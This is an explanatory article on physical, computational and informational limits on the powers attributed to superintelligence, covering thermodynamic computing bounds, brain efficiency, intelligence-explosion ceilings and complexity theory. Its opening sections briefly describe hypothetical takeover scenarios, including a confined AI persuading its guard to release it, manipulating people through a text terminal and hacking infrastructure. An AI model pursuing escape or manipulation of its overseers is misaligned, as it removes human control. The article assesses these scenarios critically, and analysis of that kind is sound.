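# Computational and physical limits on the powers attributed to superintelligence

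## What powers do the thought experiments grant, and what could rule them out?

A superintelligence is a hypothetical intellect that far exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Philosophers and computer scientists use the idea to ask what very capable machines might do, including whether they could bring about a takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes. Much of the discussion relies on thought experiments in which the agent performs a remarkable feat, such as working out the laws of physics from a few pictures or persuading the person confining it to release it. Some of these feats would violate a theorem or a law of nature. Others would only take a long time or a great deal of energy. For the rest, nobody has shown whether they are possible.

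The idea of superintelligence predates the word. *Superintelligent* (2016), Eliezer Yudkowsky's encyclopedia entry on the concept, traces it to the statistician I. J. Good, who wrote of an "ultraintelligent machine" that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Most later writers start from the definition in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which covers any mind that thinks far better than humans in almost every field that people care about. A chess program doesn't qualify, however well it plays, because it is good at only one thing. Bostrom leaves open how the intellect works and whether it is conscious.

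Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) set a higher standard than Bostrom's in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report. They use "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) for a machine about as capable as the median person at most cognitive tasks, and "ASI" (artificial superintelligence) for one that outperforms large, well-coordinated groups of human experts at virtually everything. They imagine tens of thousands of experts working for ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. An ASI would reliably outperform them in a tenth of the time or less. They chose 2010 because a group with modern tools might meet any challenge by first building a superintelligence and asking it for the answer. A machine that outperformed every individual scientist but lost to a large institute of them would satisfy Bostrom's definition, on a natural reading, but not DeepMind's.

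Both definitions compare the machine with people, and neither makes it all-knowing or all-powerful, as Genewein and colleagues state explicitly. They also describe a theoretical ceiling, the mathematical agent AIXI, which achieves the best possible average score over every task that a computer could pose, with simpler tasks counting for more. Even AIXI does not get the best score on every task. No program can carry out the calculation that defines AIXI, so real systems can only approach it from below.

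*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) instead assumes, for the sake of argument, a superintelligence with arbitrarily large cognitive ability, memory and computing power, limited only by physical law. This generous definition is useful because anything this agent cannot do is also impossible for a less capable one.

### The stipulated powers

A stipulated power is an ability that a thought experiment or scenario grants an agent without showing how the agent could get it. The original example is probably the intellect Pierre-Simon Laplace described in 1814, which knows every force and the position of every body, and so knows the future as well as the past. Modern examples are smaller in scale, but the abilities they grant are not always more modest.

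Two of the thought experiments come from Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008). He asserts that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity, as one hypothesis among others, by the third frame. In the story, humanity plays the part of the superintelligence and outwits a race of slower, less intelligent aliens. The humans trick one of them into mixing vials that arrived by post, and the contents assemble themselves into molecular machines that build better molecular machines. This takes three of the aliens' days, which is half a billion years for the much faster humans.

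A third power is perfect prediction. In *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, Yudkowsky retells a puzzle from decision theory in which a superintelligence called Omega sets out two boxes. One visibly holds a thousand dollars. The other holds a million only if Omega has predicted that the player will leave the thousand behind, and Omega has been right all 100 times so far. A fourth power is irresistible persuasion. Yudkowsky argued in 2002 that a mind both faster and better than a human one could probably take over a person's mind through a text-only terminal. The last is the power to steer a long chain of events. A confined AI makes one remark, the listener speaks to the next person in a slightly different tone, and a sequence that no human could follow ends in factories for deadly molecular machines. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) describes this scenario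 in order to reject it and reports in a footnote finding no written example, so it may be more folklore than anyone's considered view.

The thought experiments often grant stronger powers than their arguments need. Omega's run of 100 correct predictions, for example, is evidence of great skill but falls well short of proving perfection, since a predictor with 97% accuracy would manage such a run about one time in twenty. The puzzle doesn't require a perfect predictor either. Let *p* be Omega's accuracy. For a player who treats the choice as evidence of what Omega foresaw, taking only the closed box is worth *p* × $1,000,000 on average, and taking both is worth (1 − *p*) × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Taking only the closed box is therefore worth more whenever *p* exceeds 0.5005, which is barely better than guessing by coin flip.

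Bostrom's own list of powers has a different character. He remarks that if someone established that a future AI had an IQ of 6,455, nobody would know what it could actually do, and so he lists strategically important tasks instead and says that a system which excels enough at one of them has the matching "superpower". There are six:

- intelligence amplification, with which a system could raise its own intelligence;
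- strategizing, for reaching distant goals against intelligent opposition;
- social manipulation, for winning human helpers and swaying institutions;
- hacking, for taking over computers, money and infrastructure;
- technology research, for building weapons or surveillance systems;
- economic productivity, for earning wealth that buys influence and hardware.

*Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, notes that these powers are relative. An agent has the technology superpower only if its technological ability substantially exceeds that of the rest of civilization combined, so no two agents can have it at once. Skill at hacking or manipulation is measured against the skill of the agent's opponents. A theorem that limits everyone equally therefore does not remove an agent's advantage over its rivals. For example, a hacker who cannot break every cipher may still find a hole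 that the defenders overlooked.

### Where limits come from

Genewein and colleagues list the fundamental limitations of ASI in a table with six headings, which fit into five kinds of limit with little distortion.

Logical limits hold for any machine in any world. Nobody can win at tic-tac-toe against an opponent who makes no mistakes, since every move has a sound reply. DeepMind's table includes two broader limits, the halting problem and Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem. The first is that no program can tell correctly, for every program and every input, whether the run will ever stop. The second is that any consistent set of axioms that a program could list, if it is strong enough for arithmetic, leaves some statements that it can neither prove nor refute. Such results apply only to the problem as stated. The tic-tac-toe proof covers only moves on the board, and Yudkowsky observes that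 a superintelligence that badly wanted to win a real game might sabotage its opponent.

Limits from complexity theory concern how the work needed to solve a problem grows with its size, even with the best possible method. A courier visiting thirty towns has about 2.65 × 10³² possible orders, and a computer checking a billion billion of them every second would need more than eight million years to check them all. Planners routinely find the shortest route through far more than thirty towns by using methods that rule out most orders without checking them. Most of the theory's hardness theorems apply to the worst case, meaning the hardest instance of a given size. Genewein and colleagues note that approximate solutions often do well in practice with far less computation than the worst case would demand.

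Physical limits are the most familiar. A signal from Earth takes at least three minutes to reach Mars, so no mind on Earth, however fast, can steer a vehicle there in real time. Besides the speed of light, the table lists limits on the energy computing requires, the speed of computation and the amount of information a region of space can hold. It also covers limits on arranging matter. Some logically possible arrangements cannot exist in a finite space with finite energy, and moving matter into those that can exist takes time and fuel.

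Even an agent that thinks perfectly faces informational limits if it has seen too little. Twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possibilities, so a player facing two million equally likely candidates cannot be sure of naming the right one after twenty questions. *That Alien Message* concedes a limit of this kind, that data with no correlation to a quantity carry no information about it. The DeepMind table adds that instruments have finite precision, which restricts what an agent can predict and control.

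Writers about pure intellect tend to forget that the pace of physical events limits a superintelligence. Learning whether an implant lasts ten years in the body takes ten years, unless a simulation is accurate enough to replace testing in a patient. Genewein and colleagues name weather, organisms, economies and societies as systems that simulations may not model precisely enough.

### Three grades of limit

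When judging a scenario, what could change a limit matters more than where the limit comes from. A *limit in principle* follows from logic, mathematics or physical law, and no agent can exceed it, whatever its resources. A *resource limit* depends on the available energy, hardware, data or time, and more of these would raise it. A *conditional limit* holds only if some unproved conjecture is true.

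The same example can involve both a limit in principle and a resource limit. Twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 1,048,576 cases, which is a limit in principle. The player's allowance of twenty questions is a resource limit, and adding one more question doubles the bound to 2,097,152, enough to distinguish two million candidates. Arguments about superintelligence go wrong when someone proves a limit in principle and then applies it as if the number of questions were also fixed by nature.

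Conditional limits, which depend on unproven assumptions, deserve more suspicion than they usually get. The best known depends on the conjecture that P ≠ NP, which says roughly that some problems are slow to solve even though their solutions are quick to check. Most experts believe the conjecture, but nobody has proved it. A proof that P = NP would undermine any claim about the weakness of superintelligence that depends on it.

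Many feats run into no known limit of any grade, but nobody has shown that they are possible. Calling such a feat "undemonstrated" describes the evidence and does not imply that a superintelligence could or couldn't perform it.

Genewein and colleagues caution that the limits in their table do not easily settle whether an ASI could achieve a particular feat, such as curing ageing, simulating a full human brain, or restoring the pre-industrial climate and biodiversity. This is because limits apply to precisely stated problems, and feats are seldom stated precisely. AI Impacts has gathered estimates of the computation needed to match a human brain, and they range from 10¹¹ to 10⁴³ arithmetic operations per second. The lowest is John von Neumann's from 1958, and the highest is for a model that tracks the random motion of molecules. Even an exact cap on computer speed would not determine whether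 a brain could be simulated while the requirement is uncertain by 32 powers of ten. Restoring the climate and biodiversity involves several feats. Cooling the planet is a question of energy and materials, but the obstacle to reviving a species that left no trace of its genome is missing information. The hard step in ruling out most feats in the literature is showing that they require something the limits forbid.

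### Two opposite errors

One error is to grant a power by definition, as in the argument that a superintelligence excels at everything, including persuasion, and so could persuade anyone of anything. This treats "better than any human" as if it meant "without limit". Heninger and Johnson think that people often tacitly assume a superintelligence's power would be practically unbounded. In a review of Bostrom's book quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis criticizes a subtler version of the error, the assumption that a large gain in intelligence must bring a similarly large gain in power. Bostrom had pointed to the small increase in brain size and complexity that gave humans their dominance. Davis replies that a much larger increase came before it and had no such effect, and asks whether a supercomputer might be to us as an elephant is to a mouse. His objection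 leaves open whether power would follow from intelligence, but it shows that the connection has to be argued for rather than assumed by definition.

The opposite error is to conclude that a superintelligence would not be dangerous because it would not be omniscient. Yudkowsky answers that a supernova isn't infinitely hot either, but a flame-retardant suit still wouldn't protect someone from it. He grants that a superintelligence might not know exactly how many hydrogen atoms the Sun contains. But a human could not predict whether its estimate would be too high or too low, and this inability is what matters in a contest.

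Some critics of AI risk make the same mistake in a more technical form. They argue from complexity theory that returns to computing diminish so steeply that AI must stay weak. Gwern Branwen's *Complexity no Bar to AI* objects that they leave out extra resources, constant factors and the large payoffs that a small edge in intelligence can bring. *10 quick takes about AGI* (2023) goes further and denies that complexity theory has any practical bearing on the limits of AI, on the grounds that its results mainly describe deterministic methods that must solve every instance of a problem. That claim is too strong, because cryptographers choose problems whose typical instances appear to be hard, and good ciphers do keep out attackers with a great deal of hardware. A safer conclusion is that a hardness result counts against a particular feat only when it can be shown to apply to that feat.

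Both errors are mistakes about headroom, the gap between human performance at a task and the best possible. AI Impacts compares three games. Tic-tac-toe has almost no headroom because people already play it perfectly, and chess has plenty. In pinball, no intelligence can plan the next shot once the ball has bounced more than a few times, because tiny differences in its path grow too fast. A machine could still beat a human at pinball by reacting faster or keeping the ball away from the parts of the table where its path is hardest to predict.

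## How much computation does physics allow?

The laws of physics limit how many steps any device, including one that runs a mind, can take with a given amount of energy, matter and space. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, Seth Lloyd (2000) calculated what those laws would allow an "ultimate laptop" to do, meaning a computer that weighs one kilogram and fills one litre. No one knows how to build one, but no real machine of that size could do more.

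### The cost of forgetting

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing information has a minimum price in energy. Take a memory cell that holds either 0 or 1, and reset it to 0 regardless. Two possible states have become one. The laws that govern atoms never merge states in this way, since different starting points always lead to different end points, so the lost distinction must survive somewhere. It ends up in the random motion of molecules in the surroundings. Their entropy, which measures how many microscopic arrangements are possible, rises by at least *k* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin). In surroundings at temperature *T*, each erased bit therefore releases heat of at least

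*E* = *kT* ln 2.

At 300 K, roughly room temperature, this comes to about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

Ordinary logic routinely erases bits. An AND gate takes in two bits and puts out one, and three different inputs give the output 0, so an output of 0 doesn't reveal which of them went in. A NOT gate loses no information, because flipping its output recovers the input. Lloyd recounts that only operations that lose information must dissipate *kT* ln 2 of energy. John von Neumann had wrongly speculated in the 1950s that every logical operation must do so.

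### Speed, memory and distance

A second cap applies even to a computer that erases nothing. To take a step, a device must pass from one physical state to another that is distinguishable from it, and quantum mechanics limits how fast this can happen. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved that a system with average energy *E* above its lowest state needs a time of at least

*t* = π*ħ*/2*E*,

where *ħ* is Planck's reduced constant, 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. A computer can therefore perform at most 2*E*/π*ħ* operations a second, or about 6 × 10³³ for each joule available to its logic. Dividing the work among many processors doesn't raise the total, since each gets a smaller share of the energy and runs more slowly.

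Hans Bremermann earlier proposed a similar cap of *mc*²/*h* bits per second for a computer of mass *m*, where *h* is 2π*ħ*. For one kilogram, this is about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second, a quarter of the Margolus–Levitin figure. Critics objected that Bremermann had misread the uncertainty relation between energy and time, so the later theorem is safer to rely on.

Memory has a cap too. Jacob Bekenstein's bound states that a region of radius *R* containing energy *E* can hold at most

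*I* = 2π*ER*/(*ħc* ln 2) bits,

where *c* is the speed of light. A one-litre sphere containing a kilogram could hold no more than about 1.6 × 10⁴² bits. This is a very loose ceiling. When Lloyd estimated the memory of his laptop by counting the states available to hot radiation in the same volume, he got about 2 × 10³¹ bits.

The table gives his figures for one kilogram in three forms.

| One kilogram as | Operations per second | Bits of memory |
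|---|---|---|
| Hot radiation filling a litre | 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ | 2 × 10³¹ |
| Ordinary matter, about one bit per atomic nucleus | 10⁴⁰ | 10²⁵ |
| A black hole | 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ | 4 × 10¹⁶ |

The first row requires turning all the computer's mass into energy, at a temperature of 590 million kelvin. Even with only one error in ten billion operations, removing the errors would take about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun's entire output. The black hole would evaporate in about 10⁻¹⁹ seconds, and nobody knows whether it could compute. The middle row is the least far-fetched, since experimenters already store bits on single atoms. But reading out such a memory through one fast channel would take thousands of years.

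The speed of light also limits how closely a computer's parts can work together. Light takes a third of a nanosecond to cross ten centimetres, and in that time each bit of the ultimate laptop could flip about ten billion times, so its parts would have to work almost independently. Larger computers have longer delays. If a computer were built as a shell around the Sun, as wide as Earth's orbit, a signal would take more than 16 minutes to cross it. The computer could do an enormous amount of work in parallel, but any reasoning that had to combine information from across the machine would be slow.

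### Trying every key

Landauer's limit restricts how fast a computer that erases bits can break a cipher by trying every possible key. Suppose a computer at 300 K erases just one bit per key, which is a generous assumption because a real test takes many operations. One gigawatt, the output of a large power station, is enough for about 3.5 × 10²⁹ erasures a second. A 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸, or 3.4 × 10³⁸, possible values, so trying them all would take about 31 years. A machine that released its heat at 3 K would need only about four months, because the minimum energy per erasure is proportional to temperature.

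Doubling the key length to 256 bits makes trying every key impractical, even with the Sun's entire output. The Sun emits 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, enough for 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ erasures a second at 300 K. At one erasure per key, trying all 2²⁵⁶ keys would take about 3 × 10²² years, some two trillion times the age of the universe. The calculation doesn't apply to a solver that finds a flaw in the cipher and skips most of the keys. Mathematicians have not settled whether good ciphers have such flaws.

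The 31-year limit also assumes a computer that erases information. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that any computation can be done using only reversible operations. The machine keeps enough intermediate results to run backwards, copies out the answer, and then undoes everything else, recovering the energy it used. A reversible key search could step through the candidates and undo each failed test without using Landauer's minimum energy every time, so it could in principle beat the 31-year limit.

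The speed limit would still apply to a reversible computer. At one operation per key, the ultimate laptop would try 2¹²⁸ keys in less than a trillionth of a second but would need 7 × 10¹⁸ years to try 2²⁵⁶. Correcting errors would also take energy, because the bits that record them must be erased. A reversible search of 2²⁵⁶ keys that made one single-bit error per million keys would still need about as much energy as the Sun emits in 3 × 10¹⁶ years.

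Reversible hardware is far from mature. Michael Frank, one of the few researchers who work on it, said in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Michael Frank* (2020) that reversibility often adds overheads, so the best design would balance these against the energy saved. He estimated that funders had spent tens of millions of dollars on the field over several decades, compared with trillions on conventional computing. Because the field has received so little funding, its slow progress is weak evidence that the idea can't work.

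### Is the brain already near the limit?

Current chips are far from Landauer's limit. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough note by the research organisation Forethought, estimates the gap. Good chips at the time performed about 10¹³ arithmetic operations per joule. If a low-precision operation erases about ten bits, the limit allows 3 × 10¹⁹, about three million times more.

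The brain's efficiency is harder to estimate because researchers disagree about how much it computes. Forethought assumes that a human lifetime of learning is equivalent to 10²⁴ operations. Spread over thirty years, that is about 10¹⁵ operations a second, or 10¹⁴ per joule if the brain uses 10 watts. By this estimate, the brain is ten times more efficient than the chips but still falls short of Landauer's limit by a factor of 300,000.

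Jacob Cannell's essay *Brain Efficiency* disputes this kind of comparison. It argues that the brain is within about a factor of ten of its thermodynamic optimum, whereas Yudkowsky had put the gap at about a factor of a million. If Cannell is right, a machine that matches the brain will already have used most of the efficiency available to it, leaving little for a sudden leap beyond human ability.

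Cannell starts with the energy a bit needs to be reliable. With only *kT* ln 2, or about 0.018 electronvolts at room temperature, thermal noise makes a bit nearly as likely to be wrong as right. He therefore assumes 0.1 electronvolts for a switch that fails once in a hundred times and 1 electronvolt for one that almost never fails. He models a wire as a row of tiles, each about a nanometre long, and counts this energy again for every tile. The total for all the brain's wiring is between 0.1 and 1 watt. The synapses, where neurons connect, add a similar amount, because he treats the larger ones as analogue multipliers with about 8 bits of precision, and a noisy analogue signal needs some 100,000 charge carriers to be that precise. By this estimate, the brain wastes little of the 10 watts it uses.

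In *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, the pseudonymous writer DaemonicSigil disputes each step of Cannell's argument. Storing a bit reliably does take more energy, but a machine can recover most of that energy when it erases the bit, and only *kT* ln 2 has to become heat. Moving a bit has no minimum energy requirement, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy. Physics also does not require multiplication to be analogue. Cannell's 8-bit analogue operation uses around 6,000 electronvolts, while the thermodynamic minimum for a digital one is below 0.32.

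Cannell replied that he had meant conventional, irreversible computers, which do dissipate the whole energy of each bit, and that real digital multipliers need many switches with wires between them. He also conceded that he should say "limits for conventional computation" when that is what he means. This is a large concession, because he is defending a limit on one family of machines rather than the limit in principle that "thermodynamic optimum" suggests.

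Cannell's account of wires fared worse. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* reports the results of a small contest for the best technical contributions to the debate. One winner, spxtr, calculated the losses in a commercial coaxial cable 100 metres long and found that it could carry data for about 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, where Cannell had put the minimum at about 10. Another winner, Steven Byrnes, explained that the tile model fails because the voltage along a short wire rises everywhere together, so neighbouring tiles never hold different bits and no states have to merge. spxtr accepted that engineering constraints keep the much thinner wires on a chip in the range Cannell describes, but the cable is still a counterexample to his claim that the limit is a law of physics. The contest's organiser, who had once given a talk supporting Cannell's view, came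 to think the tile model was probably invalid.

Physicists whom Open Philanthropy interviewed also doubted that the brain is near the limit. In *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert points to the complicated machinery a neuron uses to send a single bit along its fibre, and expects this process to be very far from the theoretical optimum. In *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), Riedel thinks it very unlikely that the brain's computation is anywhere near Landauer's limit.

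The critics have the stronger argument about physics. Cannell may still be right that conventional hardware won't beat the brain's efficiency by much, but that wouldn't keep machines near human level, because a machine doesn't have to run on 10 watts. A one-gigawatt data centre with exactly the brain's efficiency would have the power budget of 100 million brains. A commenter on *Brain Efficiency* made the comparison that birds fly very efficiently, but a plane with a tank of jet fuel crosses the Atlantic faster.

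Cannell's remarks about speed are more convincing. He estimates that running the brain's circuitry a million times faster would raise its power consumption from 10 watts to 10 megawatts, and that a machine of the brain's size would then become hotter than the surface of the Sun. Memory was also a constraint in 2021, when a single chip could do arithmetic fast enough to run a brain-sized network but had less than a thousandth of the memory needed to hold it. A thousand chips together could hold the network and run a thousand copies at about human speed. Running one copy a thousand times faster would be much harder, so adding hardware of this kind would increase the number of copies before it increased their speed.

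### Which ceiling comes first?

An intelligence explosion is a process in which AI systems design better AI systems, which design better ones in turn. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, notes that people sometimes assume such a process would stop only at the limits of intelligence itself, and so they model the result as omniscient or perfectly rational. He lists several ceilings that it might hit:

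- intelligence itself, since even an ideal reasoner would need experiments, could lose an unbalanced game and would face some intractable predictions;
- intelligence per unit of resource, since the solar system has only one of the galaxy's 200 billion stars and expansion beyond it would be slow;
- the hardware paradigm, since the best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows;
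- the algorithmic paradigm, since the best possible neural network may make poor use of its hardware;
- training data, since the available data lack much of what some skills require, especially knowledge that people don't put into words.

Progress could also stall before any of these because of shortcomings in the AI that starts the process.

Recent trends suggest rough dates for reaching some of the ceilings. Genewein and colleagues report that computing power per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades, and that over the past decade investment in hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year and the efficiency of algorithms about threefold a year. The table combines these rates with Forethought's March 2025 estimates of the room for growth. It assumes that electricity use rises in step with investment, and that chips' computing power per joule grows as fast as their computing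 power per dollar.

| What grows | Room for growth | Growth per year | Years to the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's share of present electricity supply | 100× | 2.5× | 5 |
| Efficiency of chips in the current paradigm | 200× | 1.5× | 13 |
| AI's energy use, with solar power across the Earth | 300,000× | 2.5× | 14 |
| Efficiency of software | 10¹²× | 3× | 25 |
| Efficiency of chips, up to Landauer's limit | 3,000,000× | 1.5× | 37 |

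These dates are extrapolated from rates that may not last. The order in which the limits are reached matters more than the dates, with the electricity supply first and Landauer's limit last.

The room for hundredfold growth in the first row comes from Forethought's estimate that AI chips used 0.1–0.3% of the world's electricity in early 2025 and could perhaps reach 10–30%. The supply of chips, another resource limit, can run short even sooner. In an older estimate from the thread *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*, the world's entire electricity supply could have run about 250 million AIs at 20 kilowatts each, but Nvidia was making only a few hundred thousand high-end chips a year.

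Ord adds a limit on the pace of improvement. In the simplest models of an intelligence explosion, capability reaches infinity on a definite date. Ray Solomonoff gave an early example in 1985. Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and AI researchers running on those computers take over the work of improving them. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. This requires the rounds of improvement to become arbitrarily short. If every round takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many fit into any finite period, and since each adds a finite improvement, capability stays finite.

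Ord thinks such a floor is especially likely. An AI can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but a better method of training takes months, and a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades. He expects that the quick loops would soon run out of improvements if nothing else changed. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) reaches a similar result with a different model. If there is a limit on how much each development cycle can multiply the effect of an improvement, extra research effort can't make that effect grow by more than the limit per cycle.

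A floor of this kind rules out infinity but allows growth that is very fast by any human standard. If each round took a month and doubled capability, capability would grow 4,096-fold in a year.

Forethought's combined estimates leave room for about 10²³ times more effective compute (computing power adjusted for better software) using energy captured on Earth, and about 10³² times more using the Sun's whole output. Software accounts for just over half of the first figure's factors of ten. That part rests on a guess about how far a learning algorithm could outdo the brain, and Landauer's limit does not apply to it. Hardware alone accounts for a factor of about 10¹¹, or a hundred billion, which leaves plenty of room for machines far more capable than people. But it would add only about 37 bits to the longest key a machine could find by exhaustive search, because each extra bit doubles the number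 of keys to try.

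## Which problems stay out of reach however clever the solver?

Better hardware does little for exhaustive search, but a better method could help far more. Mathematicians have proved that no such method exists for some problems, although stories about superintelligence often assume that a clever enough mind would find one. They have only conjectured this for many other problems, including almost everything in cryptography, and in October 2026 AI systems refuted several widely trusted conjectures of this kind.

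### What no method can do

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program will eventually stop on a given input. If such a tester existed, a programmer could use it to write a second program, D, that reads any program's text, checks whether that program would halt when fed its own text, and then does the opposite. Fed its own text, D would halt if and only if it didn't halt, which is a contradiction, so the tester can't exist.

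The proof makes no assumption about how clever the tester is, so it applies to a superintelligence running on a computer. But it rules out only a single method that is right about every program. Running a program for a million steps shows whether it halts within that many. Analysis can often settle whether a particular program ever halts. Turing's simplest model of a computer allows about 17 trillion machines with five internal states and two symbols, and in 2024 an online collaboration finished working out which of them halt from a blank start. The slowest one that halts takes 47,176,870 steps. The general problem is also solvable in principle for machines with finite memory, because they must either stop or return to an earlier state. However, a machine with one kilobyte of memory could take 2⁸¹⁹² steps to do so.

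Rice's theorem extends Turing's result to every property of a program's input-output behaviour that some programs have and others lack. For example, no test can decide for every program whether it will ever leak a password. Even a superintelligent hacker therefore can't have a perfect bug-finder, and no defender can have a perfect virus scanner. A scanner can still be safe if it rejects every program it fails to verify. In Computational Complexity's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025), Lance Fortnow notes that people usually knew how well-designed programs worked. Neural networks are more like the arbitrary programs of the theorem, because people learn about them mostly by observing their inputs and outputs.

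Gödel's incompleteness theorem limits what an agent can prove from one fixed list of axioms, but the agent can adopt stronger ones. For example, the usual axioms of arithmetic can't prove Goodstein's theorem, which concerns sequences of numbers that grow enormously before falling to zero, but the axioms of set theory can. However, no mechanical procedure can supply enough true axioms to prove every true statement of arithmetic.

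The time hierarchy theorem states, roughly, that more time always lets a computer solve more problems. Some problems of size *n* take about *n*³ steps and can't be solved in *n*². Others, such as chess on boards of unlimited size, take exponential time, which outgrows every fixed power of *n*. No method can therefore quickly solve every problem that computers can solve, which rules out the power to solve any intractable problem at once. The theorem doesn't apply to ordinary chess, because its board has a fixed size, and a player there needs only better moves than the opponent's.

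Quantum computers face a proven limit on search. An ordinary computer looking for one marked item among *N*, with no clue to where it is, needs about *N*/2 looks on average. In 1996 Lov Grover found a quantum method that needs only about √*N*, and Charles Bennett and three colleagues proved that no quantum method can do substantially better. A quantum computer taking a billion search steps a second would need about 460 years to find a 128-bit encryption key, and about 8 × 10²¹ years to find a 256-bit one.

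The √*N* limit applies only when the list has no structure to exploit. Peter Shor's quantum method for factoring large numbers uses a hidden repeating pattern, which makes it enormously faster than any known ordinary method. A proof that AI found in November 2026 shows how much such speedups depend on structure. Scott Aaronson explains in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026) that the proof rules out speedups of this size for yes-or-no questions about random data.

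### P, NP and the problems in between

These theorems leave out most of the hard problems that people want to solve. P is the class of problems that some method can solve in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input's size *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check that quickly, whether or not it can find them as quickly. Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026). Checking a proposed group takes 44,850 lookups. But there are roughly 10²²²⁸ possible groups of 300 among three billion users, and nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying them all.

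A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for everything in NP, and NP-complete if it also belongs to NP. In 3-SAT, the standard NP-complete problem, the solver is given a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", each with three variables, and must decide whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all. With *n* variables in total, there are 2ⁿ choices.

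A solver can rule out some choices without trying them. Each condition excludes one of the eight settings of its three variables, so a solver that works through the conditions three variables at a time needs at most 7^(*n*/3), or about 1.91ⁿ, attempts. By 2019 researchers had a randomised method that took about 1.307ⁿ steps. That is still exponential, but the number of steps brute force needs for 100 variables would be enough for almost 260 with this method. Nobody has proved that 3-SAT lies outside P, and even if it does, only the worst cases have to be slow.

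### Does steep scaling keep AI weak?

The technologist and novelist Ramez Naam used this kind of growth to argue against a runaway rise in machine intelligence. He wrote that the difficulty of most interesting problems grows much faster than their size. A dollar buys trillions of times more computing than it did in the 1950s, yet simulating molecules is still difficult. If designing minds is a problem of this kind, each gain in intelligence will be harder to achieve than the last.

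In Naam's example, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it can design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself. The figure follows if designing a mind of intelligence *I* takes *I*² units of effort. An AI of intelligence 2 supplies two units, enough to design a mind of intelligence √2, or about 1.4, which is 70% of its own. *Complexity no Bar to AI* points out that the AI could do better by copying itself.

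In a fairer version of Naam's model, designers at level 1 can build a mind at level 2, and the square law still holds. Successive minds then reach levels 2, 2.8, 3.4 and 3.7, approaching a ceiling of 4. But that ceiling assumes fixed hardware. If effort is intelligence multiplied by computing power, ten times the computing power raises the ceiling to 40. Naam acknowledged that his curves left out new hardware, so he described a resource limit.

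In the same essay, Branwen reconstructs the wider argument in eight steps:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent needs to solve belong to hard complexity classes.
2. Agents can solve such tasks only at small sizes.
3. The best agent therefore solves only slightly larger instances than other agents do.
4. Solving slightly larger instances brings only slightly greater rewards.
5. Slightly greater rewards have small long-term consequences.
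6. An AI that becomes the best agent will therefore change little.
7. If each AI changes little, all of them together change little.
8. So the arrival of intelligent AI will have only small long-term effects.

The argument is valid, but *Complexity no Bar to AI* finds each of the first five steps doubtful or false. The first confuses the worst case with the cases that people meet in practice. Finding a travelling salesman's shortest route is NP-hard, yet researchers have found the provably shortest route through 85,900 points. This took well over a century of processor time spread across many machines, but exhaustive search would never have finished, because the number of possible routes has more than 386,000 digits. Approximation takes less computation. By 2007 researchers had a tour of 1,904,711 of the world's cities that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible. Planning software has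 also solved a 3-SAT-like problem with almost 20 million variables in under 15 seconds.

Protein folding is an awkward example for Naam, who had cited some important cases of it as exponentially hard. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and finding the best fold is NP-hard in standard simplified models. Yet in 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of most proteins in a blind contest about as accurately as laboratory measurements. The hardness results still hold, but natural selection favours chains that fold reliably, and AlphaFold learned from a large archive of measured structures and from comparisons between related proteins. It is less accurate for proteins with few known relatives. Predicting the fold of any possible chain without such data would be much harder.

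Branwen replies to the third step that complexity theory ignores constant factors, so two agents can differ enormously in speed even if the work grows at the same rate with problem size for both. An agent can also acquire more computers. How much this helps depends on how fast the work grows. The table starts from an agent that can solve problems up to size 100.

| Work at size *n* | Largest size with 1,000 times the computing | With 1,000,000 times |
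|---|---|---|
| *n*² | 3,162 | 100,000 |
| *n*³ | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 2ⁿ | 110 | 120 |

The third step is wrong for quadratic and cubic problems but right for a problem that needs 2ⁿ steps. For such a problem, using a million computers instead of one raises the largest n that can be solved in the same time by only about 20.

The fourth and fifth steps fail wherever a small advantage decides who wins. *Complexity no Bar to AI* compares the world champion Magnus Carlsen, at his peak rating of 2882, with a 2016 chess program rated 3358. The chess rating formula predicts that the program would score 94% of the points. It would win 99.8% of five-game matches if no games were drawn. Small advantages can also accumulate, as when an investor earns an extra 1% every year. Step seven leaves out how easily software can be copied. Training a human Go champion takes more than 15 years, but a champion program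 can be copied without any further training.

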